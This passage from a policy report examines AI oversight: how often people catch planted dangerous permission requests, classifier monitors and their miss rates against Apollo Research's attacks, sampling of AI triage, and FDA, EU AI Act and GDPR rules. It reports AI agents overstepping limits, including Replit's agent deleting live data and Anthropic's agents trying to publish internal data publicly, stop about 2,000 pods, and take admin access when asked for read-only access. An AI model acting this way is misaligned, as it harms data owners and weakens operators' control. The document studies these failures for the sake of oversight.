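The pattern is a better guide to the order in which work will pass to AI without human checking than to the dates. Work with many cases, quick feedback and mistakes that do little harm should pass first, and an organization that bears its own losses should move sooner than one that needs a regulator's consent. The time taken so far has varied greatly. Microsoft's cloud agent took less than a year and Google's cooling system took one to two years. American courts took fourteen years to let software make the final choice of documents, though most of that time passed before capable language models existed.

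Some measurements would move differently under the two views:

| Indicator | Latest reading | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, growth over a year | 2.4% | Stays near 2% into the 2030s | Holds above 4% for several years |
| AI-using firms in which AI has taken over an employee's task | 10% | Rises by a few points a year | Multiplies within one or two surveys |
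| Reliability of AI agents | Up 5 to 10 points in two years | Continues to lag behind accuracy | Catches up with accuracy |
| METR-based horizons compared with those inside companies, at 80% reliability | 33 times OpenAI's, 41 times Google's | The gap stays wide or grows | The gap closes |
| Approval of each prescription renewal in Utah | Still required after seven months | Remains for years | Ends soon after the first reviews |

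Productivity is the slowest of these measures to change, and it could rise because people use advisory AI for more of the day, with no change in who approves decisions. The reliability and horizon measures should move earlier. It would help most to ask firms directly which decisions their AI carries out before anyone reviews them, and the planned repeat of the Census Bureau's AI supplement could include that question.

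## Where oversight is needed first

Nobody can check everything that AI systems do, so regulators and managers have to choose where to start. They could start where AI takes actions, since it can do direct and sometimes irreversible harm there. They could start with triage and summaries, where organizations already use AI widely and nobody sees the cases it sets aside. Or they could start inside AI companies, whose agents already do core work.

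### At the point of action

Oversight is needed first for actions that nobody can undo, because only a check beforehand protects the people they affect. A manager can ignore a bad recommendation, but when Replit's agent deleted live data in 2025, the damage was done before anyone could review the step.

People also recover less well from a machine's failure if the machine had been choosing the actions. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, most of them with students, on tasks such as air traffic control and process monitoring. Within each experiment, they ranked a version of the system as more automated if it automated one of the four stages more fully or took on a later stage.

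They then calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 (more automation always went with worse performance) to +1 (more automation always went with better performance). The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90.

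The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. A newer experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), does point in the same direction as the −0.90. When the automation in a simulated air traffic control task failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been working with less automation resolved it faster.

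If the same holds in an operations team, an engineer whose agent made the last fifty repairs may be slow to take over when the agent fails. A team that lets AI act alone therefore needs both regular practice at the work and limits on what the AI may change.

### Whether people check what they approve

Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person catches mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 97% of its permission requests.

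A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.9% of all requests. Users did reject 39% of the agent's plans, which involve larger decisions. To find out whether users catch dangerous requests, someone has to plant some among the real ones.

Anthropic paid for such a test. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

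The company also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those it judges risky. The published counts give the overlap between the two:

| | Tester refused | Tester accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, and still let 110 through.

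Anthropic sells the product and has since made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The block rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The closest figure to a false-alarm rate comes from one customer, where about 10% of sessions included a block.

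Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so other differences may explain the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

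Clinicians also accept wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures do not show how often clinicians accept wrong advice in hospitals.

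Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. The review also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help, and they sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

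People can trust AI too much or too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance among physicians who received AI suggestions during a consultation. It also cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

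The best evidence against over-reliance comes from a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. It did no better than chance, and they took this as strong evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, so the test cannot show what physicians did in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

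### Why errors in triage stay hidden

Suppose a housing association receives 10,000 repair reports a month, and an AI marks 1,000 of them for urgent inspection. If the AI marks a dripping tap as urgent, the inspector notices the mistake within minutes of arriving. If it puts a report of a strange smell near a boiler among the other 9,000, nobody records an error. The smell may be harmless, or the tenant may ring again. If it turns out to be a gas leak, the file will show only that the report was still in the queue.

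People affected by a wrong action often complain. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, who knew they had lost access to the app and the income from it. Uber has appealed. By contrast, a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranks 400th hears nothing, like most of the other applicants, and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

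Some wrong actions stay hidden too, such as renewing a prescription that is slowly harming a patient. But triage errors stay hidden unless someone looks for them, and few organizations do. Even in security, only a quarter of practitioners track recall.

Summaries hide errors in a similar way, because readers cannot see what a summary leaves out. An organization can find these omissions by comparing a random sample of summaries with the full records.

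### What sampling would cost

The elusion test that lawyers use would work for the housing association too. An inspector would look into a random sample of the 9,000 reports as if the AI had marked them urgent. Ideally the inspector would not know which reports the AI had set aside, since people may check less carefully when a machine has already dismissed a case.

If 300 sampled reports contained no urgent case, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1%. Checking them with a ten-minute phone call to each tenant would take 50 hours. But at that rate, there could still be up to about 90 urgent cases among the 9,000 reports each month. To rule out as few as nine, the association would have to check about 2,550 reports, which would take 425 hours.

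The 300 checks would be enough for almost any number of reports, so sampling takes a large organization much less work per report. A national agency with 900,000 set-aside reports could show a miss rate below 1% with the same 50 hours of work. It would probably want a stricter limit, though, since 1% would mean 9,000 missed cases.

Random sampling works badly when the cases that matter are very rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the alerts a security team sets aside comes from a real attack. An analyst who opened five of them a day for 250 working days, at ten minutes each, would spend 208 hours and have about a 12% chance of finding even one attack. The team would learn more by replaying recorded attacks through its triage tool and counting how many it ranked too low, as researchers did when they tested triage agents on a simulated attack.

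The best method also depends on how soon anyone can know the right answer:

| Field | What it takes to judge one set-aside case | Main obstacle | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | About 90 seconds of reading | Reviewers disagree about relevance | A random sample that includes documents people rejected |
| Security | Ten minutes to more than an hour of investigation | Real attacks are very rare | Replayed attacks, plus a small random sample |
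| Medical imaging | A second reading, then up to two years of follow-up | The answer comes late | Matching against later diagnoses, as in the MASAI trial |
| Hiring | A full assessment of the application | Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done | Interviewing a few applicants whom the AI ranked low |

Sampling, like the audits planned in Utah, would mostly protect later cases. It would help the tenant with the gas leak only if the sample included that tenant's report.

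### Inside AI companies

Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and auto mode is the default for all of the company's own use of Claude Code. Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped there:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
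- Someone asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and it reached for a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic chose to publish these near misses, so they do not show how often such incidents happen or how many the classifier let through. The agents were doing ordinary engineering, and the likely victim in each case was Anthropic itself, which has a strong incentive to protect its own data and training jobs.

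The stronger argument for oversight here is that an unnoticed fault in the code that trains or tests a model could carry over into a product that millions of people use. If AI research is speeding up, there is less time to find such faults. Outsiders also see little of this work, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment.

Oversight would also be fairly easy to organize, because only a few companies build the most capable models. One test of the classifier shows how outside access can help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12%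 to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary work should be lower.

How urgently AI companies need oversight depends on disputed forecasts about AI research. If progress is gradual, mistakes inside these companies mostly affect the companies themselves, and hospitals or courts need oversight sooner.

### Rules that treat advice more lightly than action

Several laws already draw a line between AI that advises and AI that decides, and put most of the duties on the second kind.

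In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

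The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore fall outside device rules, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The American law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not said which decisions count as time-critical.

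The agency also said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One example is a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Software that makes recommendations to patients is still a device, so a service like Utah's prescription AI would not qualify for the exemption.

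The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system in those areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The Act's recitals give translating documents and sorting incoming documents into categories as examples. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Software that converts CVs into a standard format could be exempt, while software that scores the applicants would not be.

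The 2026 amendments to the Act kept its main provisions and risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the duties from which Article 6(3) exempts companies do not apply.

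Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is already in force and led to Uber's fine. It restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

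A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve every result without reading it. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. In 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Analysis can therefore count as a decision in European law if the person who receives it mostly follows it.

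The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22, but they are not law. An early 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on the final text come next.

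Britain, by contrast, has generally allowed significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards, with stricter rules for decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records.

### Whether the duties are in the right place

Regulating advisory tools more lightly makes sense if people check the advice. A wrong recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that person is responsible. Advisory uses are also far more common, so a regulator that had to approve every summarizing tool would have less time for software that changes prescriptions, and patients or tenants in a long queue would wait longer for help. The FDA's exemption fits this reasoning well because it doesn't cover software whose advice nobody has time to check.

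Evidence on how people check advice weakens the argument for regulating AI less when a person reviews its output. The FDA's lighter rules apply only if a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, but doctors who can review advice may still follow it when it is wrong. If they accept nearly every recommendation, the lighter rules cover a system that in practice acts alone. Rules that depend on a person taking part also give companies a reason to keep one in the process, even if that person never changes a result.

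Triage is a further problem because these rules mostly concern who decides a case. In the housing association, people decide what to do about each of the 1,000 urgent reports, but the AI decides that nobody will look at the other 9,000 yet. This may not look like a decision because it only sets the order of work. Under the SCHUFA ruling it could count as one, but only where the ranking largely determines an outcome that significantly affects a person.

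Regulators could keep the lighter rules but make them depend on evidence. A company that claims its staff review the AI's advice would have to show how many planted errors the staff catch, and one that uses AI for triage would have to check a sample of what the AI sets aside. Small organizations would struggle with the cost, so vendors might have to pool results from many customers. The present division of duties would be sound if staff caught most planted errors, but if they caught one in seven, as in Anthropic's test, regulators should treat the software as if it were making the decisions.

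The three starting points need different tools, so they compete for staff less than they seem to. Irreversible actions need limits and checks before the AI acts, and should come first where a mistake could kill someone or destroy records. Triage needs sampling, which most large organizations could begin now without slowing the work. AI companies need outside testers with access to internal systems.

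### What to measure at each permission level

An organization that raises an AI system's permission level should keep the measurements from the lower levels, because a system that acts alone still has to gather and analyse information first.

| Permission level | Failure that is easy to miss | What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The AI ranks an important case too low or leaves a fact out of a summary | Share of set-aside cases that mattered; share of summaries with a serious omission | Examine a random sample of set-aside cases, and compare some summaries with the full records |
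| Recommend | People follow wrong advice or ignore good advice | Share of wrong recommendations that people reject; accuracy with and without the AI | Plant known errors, and have people decide some cases before they see the AI's advice |
| Act after human approval | People approve requests without reading them | Share of planted bad requests that people refuse, early and late in a shift | Insert harmless test requests that look dangerous |
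| Act alone | A harmful action goes unnoticed, or staff can no longer do the work themselves | Rate of harmful actions; time to notice and reverse them; staff performance when the AI is off | Audit a random sample of actions, practise restoring systems, and run regular drills without the AI |
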